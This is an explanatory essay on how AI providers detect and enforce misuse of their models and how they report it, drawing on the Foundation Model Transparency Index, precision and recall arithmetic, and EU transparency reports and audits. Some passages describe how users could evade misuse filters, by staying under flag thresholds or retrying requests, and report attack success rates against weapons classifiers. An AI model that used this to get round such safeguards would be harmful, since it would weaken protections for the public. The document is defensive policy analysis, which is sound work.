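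The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest comparison of what AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produces the index with researchers from several other universities. The third edition, from December 2025, appears to be the latest.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 one-point indicators. The indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. Each has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer.

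Seven companies submitted their own answers, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The researchers compiled the answers for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM (2025). They used an AI agent to help find information and checked everything it found by hand. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy, but some companies also stopped publishing things they had disclosed before. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report in 2025, compared with 74% in 2024.

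Two indicators concern acceptable use policies. One is whether a company explains how it detects, reviews and responds to violations, and the other is whether it publishes enforcement statistics.

| Company | Explains enforcement | Publishes statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's zero for explaining enforcement is harsh, because it reflects a careless answer more than a lack of public information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI answered the enforcement question with one sentence about its model refusing to make certain images, which the researchers reasonably rejected. But in another answer, OpenAI described live monitoring for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, which triggers action against accounts. Its EU report for 2024 also describes warnings, account closures and appeals.

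Amazon, by contrast, earned its point with a single sentence naming Bedrock's abuse detection service. Anthropic earned its point for statistics by reporting 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals from early 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The researchers' example of a good answer was a quarterly report that counted violations by type, which Anthropic's figures don't do. Under their rules, a company could also earn the point by admitting that it didn't enforce its policy at all.

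So the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1 can be small, and neither indicator covers mistakes. A company could get full marks on both without disclosing how many innocent customers it had banned.

### Did OpenAI become more secretive about enforcement?

OpenAI's total score fell by 14 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Of the six companies scored in every edition, OpenAI and Meta were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI did, and more. The two exceptions were a reward programme for people who find flaws in its AI and a policy on keeping and deleting data.

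However, the 14 points don't measure how much less OpenAI disclosed about enforcement, because they cover all 100 indicators, many of which the researchers had rewritten. The enforcement indicators were different in the 2023 and 2024 editions, so even the zeros on the two current ones can't be compared directly with the older scores.

OpenAI gave little information in its 2025 answers. It didn't respond when asked for enforcement statistics, and it didn't disclose how much people used its models through each channel, such as ChatGPT or the API, or which outside products used them most.

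OpenAI has published more since then. A page it updated in May 2026 lists its detection methods and the actions it may take, and explains how to appeal, which would probably be enough for the first point. The data files from its EU report for 2025 might earn the second point, since the indicator requires only some counts of violations or actions.

### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google described its monitoring to the researchers more fully than OpenAI did, covering the main steps on its cloud platform. But when they asked for statistics, Google pointed to its EU transparency reports and its figures on government requests to take down content. According to Stanford CRFM, the EU reports contained no enforcement details about Gemini, and the figures on government requests weren't what the researchers had asked for.

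Google told the researchers that more than seven million developers were building with Gemini, five times as many as a year earlier, but did not say how many it had warned or suspended. It also said it had no data on which outside products use Gemini most. If that is true, it might struggle to count the applications affected by its enforcement, but it could still count the projects and accounts it closes.

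According to Stanford CRFM, Amazon told the researchers that it doesn't publish enforcement statistics for Bedrock or for nova.amazon.com, where people can chat with its own models. Amazon also described Bedrock's abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review. That description is now out of date for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

Another indicator covered how companies handle reports of misuse. To earn the point, a company had to explain publicly how to report an incident, how quickly it would respond, and whether it would publish the result. Google and Amazon offered forms for reporting abuse but didn't explain how quickly they would respond or whether they would publish the result, and OpenAI gave no answer. A parent who reported a dangerous homework helper to any of the three would therefore have had no published deadline for a response.

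Microsoft wasn't among the 13 companies. Its documentation describes monitoring on Azure in more detail than Amazon's does for Bedrock. But Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how many Azure customers it has warned or suspended over their use of AI models, or in how many cases its human reviewers disagreed with the software.

Microsoft and Amazon publish regular transparency reports under the Digital Services Act, and the European Commission links to them. Microsoft's reports cover its search engine, Bing, and Amazon's cover its online shop. A developer who loses access to Bedrock, Amazon's AI model platform, has no equivalent report on how the company moderates that service.

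## Which figures would let an outsider judge the monitoring?

In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI cited a 42% improvement in its moderation model, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Because that measure covers every possible threshold, it can't show how many GPTs the software wrongly removes, or how many harmful ones it misses, at the threshold OpenAI uses.

The number first appeared in OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). OpenAI compared the old and new models on a deliberately hard set of examples in 40 languages, and the new model did better in 98% of the languages. OpenAI called the test "multilingual" in that post but "multimodal" in the EU report, so it isn't clear whether it included images.

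The biggest gain was in Telugu, an Indian language, where the score rose 6.4-fold. A perfect score is 1, so the old model scored at most about 0.16 in Telugu. Developers with Telugu-speaking users would probably have wanted to know that before OpenAI raised the score.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is more useful because it gives the scores themselves. On public test data, the model scored 0.95 for sexual content, 0.83 for statements of intent to self-harm, 0.67 for self-harm instructions and 0.64 for threatening harassment. The homework company could conclude it needs something better to catch self-harm instructions.

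Even these scores depend on the share of violations in the test. A classifier that guesses at random gets a score about equal to that share, so it would score about 0.5 if half of the examples broke the rules and 0.001 if one in 1,000 did. A good score on a test with many violations is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier works on real traffic, where violations may be very rare.

### Why most flags can be mistakes

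Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests, of which 10,000 break its rules. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which both sound good.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Permitted | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 108,900 | 9,891,100 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,900 flagged requests are violations, so precision is about 8%, and about 11 of every 12 flags are mistakes. Yet the filter classified 9,899,100 of the 10 million requests correctly, so its accuracy is 99%, slightly worse than the 99.9% it would have reached by flagging nothing.

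Precision is so low because there are 999 permitted requests for every violation, and wrongly flagging 1% of them produces about ten false flags. If one request in ten broke the rules, the same filter would have a precision of 91%. A provider's overall precision may therefore be a poor guide for any one developer. If the homework company's pupils break the rules less often than other users do, a larger share of the flags on their messages will be wrong.

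Small changes in the false positive rate also greatly affect precision. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers refused, the filter would wrongly flag about 5,000 requests instead of 99,900, and precision would rise to 64%.

A figure of 8% would be fine if each flag only sent the request to a second, more careful classifier, but terrible if each flag closed an account. A provider should therefore publish precision for the actions that affect people, such as blocks and suspensions, as well as for the initial flags.

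The same thing happens with real data. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. About 5.9% of the comments were toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, 58% of them toxic, and missed two-thirds of all toxic comments. Its accuracy was still nearly 95%, barely better than the 94% it would have scored by removing nothing.

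### Looking for 1,000 requests among 9.9 million

Measuring precision takes fairly little work. If reviewers checked a random 1,000 of the 108,900 flagged requests, they would find about 83 violations and could estimate that precision was probably between 7% and 10%.

To measure recall, they also have to estimate how many violations the filter missed. In this example, it missed 1,000 among 9.9 million unflagged requests. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would contain about one of them.

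That is too few to be useful, because the result would depend mostly on luck. A provider acting in good faith could publish a recall estimate of 100%, 90% or 82%, depending on whether the sample contained zero, one or two violations. There is a 36% chance that it would contain none.

Wei and colleagues aimed for an estimate within 20% of the true value, 95% of the time. To meet that standard here, reviewers would have to read about 950,000 unflagged requests. At a minute each, that would take nine people more than a year.

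The researchers recommend **stratified sampling**. A second classifier scores the unflagged requests, and the provider sorts them into groups by score. Reviewers check a random sample from each group, concentrating on the groups where they are most likely to find violations. The provider then scales up each group's result to the group's full size.

Suppose the second classifier picks out the 100,000 most suspicious of the unflagged requests, and these include 900 of the 1,000 missed violations. Reviewers check 5,000 requests from this group and 5,000 from the remaining 9.8 million. They would find about 45 violations in the suspicious group. Since they checked one in 20 of those requests, the provider would estimate that the group contains 900 violations, and would usually put recall somewhere between 89% and 93%. The provider would learn much more from these 10,000 reviews than from the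 same number before.

When violations are this rare, the method's estimates can vary widely from sample to sample. The reviewers will normally find nothing in the large group, but about one time in 20 they will find one of its 100 violations. Each request in that sample stands for almost 2,000 others, so this discovery would triple the estimated number of misses and reduce estimated recall to about 76%. A provider should therefore publish the range of plausible values with its best estimate, and say how many violations its reviewers found.

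A bad second classifier would waste reviewers' time, but it wouldn't bias the result, because people make the final judgement about each sampled request. In a simulation using the news comments, the best version of stratified sampling saved up to half the work. Toxic comments were about 400 times as common among the unfiltered comments as missed violations are in this example, so the saving for an AI provider could be quite different.

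Providers can also test recall by sending their own filters requests they know are forbidden, as Anthropic did with its 10,000 artificial attempts. This takes little effort and can be repeated after every update, but it only measures how well the filter catches attacks that somebody has thought of. To find out what the filter misses in real use, the provider has to sample real requests. That sample would leave out customers with zero data retention unless they helped.

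### What successful appeals can prove

Counting successful appeals is much easier than sampling, but many people who lose an account or a post unfairly never appeal. Davy gives an example from Meta in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, the company's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed about the same, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Meta had probably begun removing more posts that didn't break its rules, but nobody could calculate how many from those figures.

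In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Meta employees Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) treat the number of reversed removals as a minimum for the number of mistaken removals. Their reasoning is that a company admits a mistake when it reverses a removal after reviewing the same evidence under the same rules.

In their example, a company promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million items and later reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. It has missed its target even if every removal that nobody appealed was correct. This conclusion would be wrong only if more than 36% of the reversals restored items that had been rightly removed, for instance out of goodwill.

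The same approach works for recall. Suppose the company also removed 140,000 items only after people reported them. Even if all one million of its original removals were correct, it caught at most 88% of the violations on its own.

These limits can show only that a company did badly. A company could also improve its apparent record by rejecting more appeals. Outsiders sometimes disagree with such rejections. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the platform decisions in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. People choose which cases to take to these bodies, so the figure doesn't apply to rejected appeals in general.

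The number of bans reversed on appeal gives a minimum for the number of mistaken bans, but it may reveal very little about the actual number. Anthropic's reversals in the first half of 2026 came to about 0.4% of its bans, and granting every appeal would have raised that to only 3.5%. If 10% of the bans had been mistakes, these counts could not have shown it.

Outsiders also have no target to compare these figures with. The Digital Services Act requires some companies to publish how their software performed, but not to commit to a level of performance beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to publish a target in advance. They acknowledge that a company might choose an easy one, and suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally. Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test how often the method would catch anything.

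### What a useful report would contain

An AI provider's report on its monitoring should give readers enough information to redo the main calculations. That requires at least the following.

| The provider should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which services and customers the figures cover | API developers may be missing, or mixed up with chatbot users |
| What it counts as one case | Blocking one request is very different from suspending a developer with 5,000 customers |
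| What counts as a violation, and under which version of the rules | A stricter rule can create thousands of new violations overnight |
| Total requests checked, flagged and blocked, and total developers warned, suspended and closed | A low error rate can still mean a large number of mistakes |
| How it sampled, who judged the sample and the margin of error | A sample of appealed cases can give a very different result from a random one |
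| Precision and recall for each category and language | A good average can hide a model that barely works in Telugu |
| How long it took to act, including in the slowest cases | A typical time of one hour is little comfort if one case in ten takes a month |
| Appeals received and granted, matched to the period of the original decisions | Otherwise this year's reversals may belong to last year's bans |
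| Changes to the rules, software or counting since the last report | Readers may mistake a new definition for an improvement |
| The target it set beforehand | Without one, a company can describe almost any result as good |

Providers should report figures for API developers separately from those for chatbot users. They should also count cases in which they blocked one end user separately from cases in which they cut off the whole application. The homework company could then see how often a few badly behaved users cause everyone else to lose access.

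Providers should be able to produce many of these figures. Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at the design company Canva, writes that technology companies rely on measures such as precision and recall internally. Recall would take more work to measure than precision, and a provider may not be able to measure it for every category in every language. It could start with the largest groups and list the ones it hasn't measured.

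The details would make a big difference to OpenAI's statement that it uses human raters to "periodically review the outputs of the relevant systems for accuracy". A reader can't check that or learn anything from it about the results. Here is a version that a reader could check, in which all the numbers are invented:

> Between January and June 2027, our software removed 20,000 GPTs from the store without human review and passed 300,000. Reviewers who didn't know the software's verdict checked a random sample of 1,000 removed GPTs and 2,000 passed ones against our January 2027 usage policies. They found that 930 of the removed GPTs and 40 of the passed ones broke the rules. Precision was therefore 93%, give or take 1.6 percentage points. We estimate that the software missed about 6,000 GPTs that broke the rules and that its recall was 76%, with a likely range of 70% to 82%. Builders appealed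 against 1,500 removals, and we reversed 600. Our rules and methods have not changed since the last report.

From this, a reader can work out that about 1,400 of the removals were mistakes and that appeals corrected fewer than half of them. The reader can also check whether the figures contradict each other. If OpenAI had reversed 2,000 removals, a precision of 93% would be hard to believe. Agarwal and colleagues show that such a contradiction is evidence of a measurement problem, such as an unrepresentative sample or appeals from the wrong period. It wouldn't by itself prove that the software was bad.

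The invented report still has gaps, though it is only seven sentences long. It doesn't include results by language or category, or how long a builder's appeal takes.

### How social networks filled in the EU's template

Social networks have already had to publish figures of this kind, so their reports are a good test of whether a list of requirements is enough. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that eight large platforms made using the EU's standard templates, covering the second half of 2025, and found data quality problems in all eight.

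The table shows what the platforms reported about their automated moderation. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of content that would have to break the rules for those figures to be consistent.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
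| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |

Suppose 1,000 of the items TikTok counted broke the rules. With a recall of 93.8%, its software caught 938 of them and missed 62. With a precision of 97.6%, it also flagged about 23 permitted items, making 85 mistakes in total. TikTok's accuracy was 91.8%, so those 85 mistakes must be 8.2% of the items counted. That comes to about 1,037 items, of which 1,000 broke the rules.

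Far fewer than 96% of TikTok posts break its rules. If the three figures describe the same content, that content must have consisted almost entirely of violations, such as posts that TikTok had already removed. TikTok's recall figure would then leave out violations that nobody found, which recall is supposed to account for.

Social Media Today's coverage of the same report supports this reading. It put the share of all violating content that TikTok's automated systems had dealt with without human review at 93.8%, the same percentage that appears as recall in the study. TikTok therefore seems to have reported the share of its enforcement that software handled alone, which is useful to know but measures automation rather than recall. If TikTok dismissed half of its moderators, and they had been finding violations that the software missed, this figure would rise even though the software had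 not improved.

YouTube's figures have the opposite problem. It reported an accuracy of 98.9%, but its reported recall, the share of violations its software caught, was only 0.15%, or about one in 670. Since roughly 1% of the content broke the rules, a system that flagged nothing would have been about as accurate. It is hard to believe that YouTube's software is that ineffective, so the company may have defined recall in an unusual way. For adverts, it reported a recall of almost 100%.

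Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same content. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy must be at least about 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have calculated the figures from different samples.

Facebook reported that its software missed almost half of the violations. That result is less flattering than most platforms' figures but easier to believe, because it is what one would expect an actual check to find. Ranking the platforms by recall would put Facebook near the bottom, below TikTok and X, but the companies may not have measured the same thing.

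The platforms were also supposed to break down their accuracy figures by language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content. An AI provider could have the same difficulty with images, or with a pupil who switches between French and Arabic mid-question.

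Trujillo and colleagues were also able to compare the reports with an EU database in which platforms must record individual moderation decisions. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, the two sources should have matched. Facebook's figures were fairly close, at 172 million in the report and 184 million in the database. But YouTube reported 30 million actions on users' content and recorded only 170,000 in the database, and LinkedIn reported 4 million and recorded 150,000.

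No such public database exists for API enforcement, so nobody could have made this comparison for OpenAI's or Anthropic's API customers. An auditor with access to a provider's internal records could do something similar by checking whether the number of suspended developers in the report matches the number in the company's logs.

### How TikTok's accuracy went from 94% to 99%

TikTok's earlier reports show why a company should explain its definitions in every report. For September 2023, TikTok reported an accuracy of about 94% for its automated moderation of videos and adverts, defined as the share of appealed items that it didn't reinstate. For the following three months, it reported 98.6%, but this was the share of items for which the original decision was "upheld or maintained", and it covered a broader range of automated actions.

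The new definition could have produced the whole improvement. Suppose TikTok removed 1,000 videos, received 100 appeals and reinstated six videos. With the same software, its accuracy would be 94% under the first definition and 99.4% if it counted every unchallenged removal as correct.

The reported accuracy then barely changed for a while. TikTok (2025) reported 99.1% for the second half of 2024, and TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The second announcement cited the number as evidence of improvements in "both precision and consistency" but didn't define accuracy.

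For the second half of 2025, the first period under the EU's templates, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions had been "confirmed as correct". Its software may have become less accurate, or TikTok may have started measuring more carefully. Social Media Today's quotation doesn't show who confirmed the decisions or whether they checked a random sample. If TikTok again counted unchallenged removals as correct, the true precision could be much lower.

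Even if the 97.6% accuracy rate is correct, the software made many mistakes. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in those six months. If software made 93.8% of these removals and 2.4% of those were wrong, it wrongly removed about 2.5 million items.

The total also needs a note on what it counts. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reported that the new total included comments for the first time. TikTok had reported only 27.8 million removals for the previous six months, so removals appear to have quadrupled, and a reader who missed the change might conclude that TikTok had become far stricter or that its users' behavior had become far worse.

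### Showing companies what a good answer looks like

The EU's templates include the right measures, but companies still interpreted them differently. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, particularly of what counts as automated moderation. They also recommend letting companies add information in a controlled way, so that YouTube, for instance, could report on adverts separately without departing from the format.

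A worked example of a recall calculation, including the missed violations, could also help, like the sample answers that Wan and colleagues wrote for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company that has seen one has less excuse for reporting a different figure as recall.

Publishing an example disclosure isn't enough if companies still get credit for disclosing less, as Anthropic did on the index's indicator for enforcement statistics. A regulator or industry body could publish a complete example for API monitoring, using invented figures like those for the 20,000 removed GPTs, and require every provider to report its own data in the same fields.

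Software could then check a report's arithmetic before publication. Trujillo and colleagues propose a similar check for the format of the EU's files. An arithmetic check could have flagged Snapchat's accuracy figure as needing an explanation, though it couldn't show whether the reviewers had judged the sample fairly.

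## What should be kept from the public, and who should see it instead?

Providers have good reasons to keep some details of their monitoring secret, but few of those reasons apply to totals, error rates or the results of appeals.

### The reasons companies gave

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, recorded companies' reasons for withholding information, mostly on subjects other than the monitoring and filtering of applications. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It was concerned that details of its training data could help people plant harmful material in it, and that figures on computing power could help competitors and "bad actors" work out how it builds its models. It also treated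 a model's total cost as highly confidential.

Some companies refused to take part. One said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that focuses on business customers, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all have that focus.

None of this explains the missing enforcement figures. OpenAI didn't respond when Stanford CRFM asked for them. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* and *Google Transparency Report*, neither Amazon nor Google argued that publishing the figures would do any harm. Concern about revealing how much computing power went into a model is not a reason to withhold the number of developers a company has suspended.

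Companies may also withhold enforcement figures because they fear lawsuits, though they are less keen to mention this. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a model's risks could lead to lawsuits, and enforcement figures could have the same effect. For example, a parent suing over a toy's dangerous conversations could cite figures showing that the provider's filter missed four in ten such conversations. It is understandable that companies want to avoid this, but it is a poor reason to keep the figures from the public.

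### Would publication help people avoid detection?

The best argument for secrecy is that people can use what a provider discloses to evade its checks. Suppose a provider reviews any account that sends five flagged requests in a day. Someone who knew that could send four, stop, and resume the next day. An attacker needs to find only one such gap, while the provider may need weeks to redesign its checks. Facts that might reveal little individually could also let someone work out what the provider withheld when combined, as Google argued about computing power.

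The argument that disclosure helps attackers evade detection justifies hiding exact thresholds, detection rules and the examples a provider uses to test its classifiers, but not how many accounts the provider closed, how many appeals succeeded or whether the figures include the API. Knowing that 7% of suspensions were mistakes, for example, wouldn't help an attacker avoid suspension.

Providers already publish facts that are more useful to an attacker than these. OpenAI publishes how long it normally keeps its abuse monitoring logs, which would help somebody planning a three-month project. Anthropic reports the child abuse images it found by matching known files separately from those its classifier found, and OpenAI publishes a total for its child safety reports.

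In its GPT-4 system card, which Wan and colleagues quote, OpenAI also explained that it warned, suspended or banned people who repeatedly broke its rules, and investigated unusual API traffic to find new kinds of abuse. The card for o3, a later model, had much less about enforcement. OpenAI has since published a list of its detection methods, so it evidently doesn't consider a general description dangerous.

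Wan and colleagues make a similar argument about how companies protect their models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies described their defences well enough to earn a point, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers believe that disclosing this much detail does little or no harm to security.

### Customers, pupils and trade secrets

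A provider that named every developer it suspended could ruin an innocent one. Schools might drop a homework helper, for example, over an accusation that turned out to be false. Even totals that name no one can identify a developer if the numbers are very small. If a report showed that one maker of children's products in Malta lost access in March, and only one Maltese tutoring site went offline that month, competitors would know which company had lost access.

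The provider could replace any count below ten with "fewer than 10". It would also have to stop readers from working out the number by subtraction. If a table gives a total of 57 suspensions and the visible rows add up to 50, the hidden row must be 7. Rounding the total or hiding a second row prevents this.

Sometimes users' safety should outweigh the developer's privacy. Parents who had bought a Kumma bear had good reason to want to know that OpenAI had suspended its maker. A provider that has confirmed a danger to users could name the application if the developer has had a chance to respond and people are still using the product.

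Pupils' messages need more protection than the developer's reputation. A public report doesn't need to quote them. An auditor would have to read some of them to check the provider's figures, but could do so on the provider's computers, with names removed.

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold some figures than others. If a provider reported checking 10 million requests in March and 15 million in June, competitors would learn how fast its business was growing. But precision, recall and the false positive rate are ratios, so a provider can publish them without revealing its exact volume of traffic, and it could give that volume as a broad range. It should still publish the exact number of developers it suspended, because otherwise the public can't tell whether a 2% error rate affected three companies or 3,000.

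Companies also disagree about what needs to be secret. IBM publicly estimated that one of its models cost $10 million to build, while Google refused to give that kind of figure.

### Misleading comparisons

Suppose two providers each receive 10,000 forbidden requests, and one catches 9,000 while the other catches 2,000. The first provider is better at catching them, but it would report more than four times as many violations, and a careless headline could make it look more dangerous. A company might reasonably fear that improving its detection would count against it.

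The previous section showed that this fear is justified, since social networks using the same template reported quite different things as recall. But people compare providers anyway, with worse information. Anthropic, for example, didn't explain the jump in its bans in 2026, so a reader could attribute it to criminals, overly strict software or a change in counting. Publishing recall and clear definitions alongside the totals would make such comparisons fairer.

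### Recall for biological weapons

A low recall figure can itself help an attacker. If a provider announced that it caught only 60% of requests for help with biological weapons, some people would conclude that such a request was worth trying. If five providers published their figures, an attacker would know which one to try first.

Even a high catch rate may not be reassuring if people can keep trying. Suppose a filter catches 90% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent. Somebody who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after three flagged requests, the chance falls to 27%, unless the person can open another account. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal, so the true chance could be higher.

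A published figure would tell attackers about a filter without the risk of losing an account, which they take each time they test it themselves. But the company with the worst classifier gains the most from secrecy, because the public can't press it to improve a figure it hasn't published.

Companies already publish some related results. Anthropic disclosed that 4.4% of artificial attacks got past an early version of its weapons classifiers. Stanford CRFM gives an invented sample answer for one indicator, in which the success rate of attacks about designing bioweapons fell from 62% to 12% after the company added safeguards. Google did not release the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its safeguard tests, citing "safety and security reasons". Withholding prompts that defeat a filter makes sense because they are ready-made attacks, but publishing the overall results doesn't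 carry the same risk.

Results from artificial attacks are also safer to publish than recall on real traffic, because the company can fix the weaknesses it finds before releasing the model. A sensible compromise for real traffic would be to give a regulator the exact figure immediately and tell the public only whether it meets a minimum set in advance, such as 95%.

Under this compromise, if a company reports twice a year that it has met the minimum and then reports nothing, everyone will guess that it failed. The company should therefore have to improve the classifier or restrict the model before the publication date. Similarly, when Amodei disclosed a release pause on 30 November 2026, attackers learned that Anthropic's misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models, but most of them couldn't use those models.

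### Who should see what

| Information | How much it helps an evader | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the figures cover the API | Not at all | Everyone |
| Numbers of warnings, suspensions and appeals | Very little | Everyone, with small counts hidden |
| Precision and false positive rates | Little | Everyone |
| Recall for common categories, such as harassment | Somewhat | Everyone |
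| Recall for biological weapons or hacking | A lot, if it is low | Regulator and auditor; the public learns whether it meets the minimum |
| Requests that led to a suspension | Depends on the category | The developer concerned; an auditor sees a sample |
| Exact thresholds and detection rules | A great deal | Regulator and auditor |
| Records of many customers' traffic | Depends on the detail | Auditor; approved researchers, with identities removed |

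A provider can usually tell a suspended developer more than it tells the public, because the requests came from the developer's own application. The homework company would need to know which rule was involved, when the violations happened, which safety identifiers they were linked to and whether a person had reviewed the decision. It could then find the pupil responsible, or show that the messages were about a novel. The provider has to be more careful in cases involving weapons or hacking, since a dishonest developer could use each explanation to improve its next attempt, but the provider could still name the rule and give the dates.

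EU law already requires online platforms to give people reasons when they restrict content or accounts. The accounting firm KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 23 very large services. Many of the explanations these services sent to users didn't give the legal basis, mention whether software was involved or explain how to appeal. But negative opinions from auditors on the basic duty to provide reasons fell to 5% of cases, from 26% a year earlier.

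### What the EU's audits achieved

These audits show what might happen if outside firms checked AI providers' enforcement figures. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although auditors gave negative opinions on only 6% of the individual obligations. Failing one obligation is normally enough to fail the whole audit.

The overall opinions weren't consistent either. X passed every individual obligation, sometimes with comments, but its auditor gave it a negative overall opinion because of the European Commission's investigations into the company. Facebook and Instagram were also under investigation, but their auditors gave no overall opinion. KPMG also found that auditors used different testing methods and didn't always explain which they had used for each obligation.

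The audits were weakest on accuracy and error rates, the figures that matter most here. Some auditors gave a "positive with comments" opinion to transparency reports that omitted these rates, even though the Act requires them. They also noted cases where the published numbers didn't match the company's internal data. These audits largely predate the EU's standard templates, so auditors may become stricter now that the law specifically requires precision and recall.

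An auditor should have to repeat an AI provider's measurement as well as check that the report contains a number. The auditor could draw a new sample from the provider's logs, have its own reviewers judge the requests without seeing how the software had classified them, and compare the results.

The auditor's independence is another problem, because the company pays its own auditor. The Act tries to limit this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result and barring a firm from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row. KPMG isn't a neutral observer of this system, since it performs audits itself. Amazon's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) names it as the auditor for the year to June 2025.

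That document also shows a strength of the system. Amazon had to publish its response to each of the auditor's recommendations, so customers can check a year later whether it did what it promised. But the shopping site Temu hadn't published a report by December 2025, although its first audit was due.

A regulator has more power than an auditor, but might not use it to examine enforcement figures. By KPMG's count, the European Commission had sent 58 formal requests for information under the Act, 15 of which led to investigations. Three investigations had concluded, two with binding promises and one with a €120 million fine for X. Transparency reporting ranked eighth of nine subjects by number of requests. KPMG suggests the Commission needs to ask less about this subject because it can consult its public database of moderation decisions. A regulator would have to request records of API suspensions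 from the provider.

### Access for approved researchers

Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to national regulators for access to very large services' internal data. The services received no such requests during the period covered by the 2025 audits because the detailed rules weren't yet in force. Auditors marked the main duties as "not applicable" for roughly half of the services and gave mostly positive opinions on the unused procedures of the rest.

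The rules deal sensibly with trade secrets. A company can object that a request would endanger its security or confidential information, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. An AI provider could, for instance, let researchers run their calculations on its computers and take away only the results.

Researchers will probably learn little about API applications from this access, because the EU designated ChatGPT, not OpenAI's API. Voluntary access has so far had the same gap, since Anthropic's pilot with three outside institutions included no data from API customers. With better access, researchers could find out whether providers wrongly flag educational applications more often than others, which the homework company can't learn from its own traffic.

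### Protecting people who test without permission

Auditors and approved researchers rely on the provider's records, but outside testers can test the application themselves, as the consumer group PIRG did when it found out what Kumma would discuss with a child. But a tester who sends forbidden requests can look exactly like an abuser. Klyman warned in 2024 that strict enforcement of usage policies can become a barrier to research. A provider could close a tester's account halfway through a study, or sue for breach of its terms.

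Some researchers therefore want a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testers. Longpre and colleagues, whose recommendations helped inspire the 2025 index's indicators, proposed protection against both lawsuits and account suspensions. Testers need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't help someone who loses access. The index's indicator is narrower, covering only whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against such testers.

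Providers can fairly object that criminals would claim to be researchers. A safe harbor could require testers to register beforehand, use only their own accounts and report dangerous findings privately. An independent body could hold the list of registered accounts and keep it from the provider's enforcement staff until the test ends, since they might otherwise watch those accounts more closely than usual.

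Google chooses and pays a small set of outside groups to examine its models before release. The groups design their own tests, write their reports independently and can turn the safety filters down or off. This gives them far more access than a stranger would get and helps them find out what the model can do. But Google doesn't name the groups, and a test with the filters off can't show whether the filters work.

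Civil society groups also want companies to publish more. Ranking Digital Rights (2025), which scores technology companies on their policies, asked Amazon for detailed disclosures about its enforcement decisions and appeals. It had assessed the voice assistant Alexa, but developers could use the same kind of information about Bedrock. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the subjects they studied, and suggest that governments consider stepping in.

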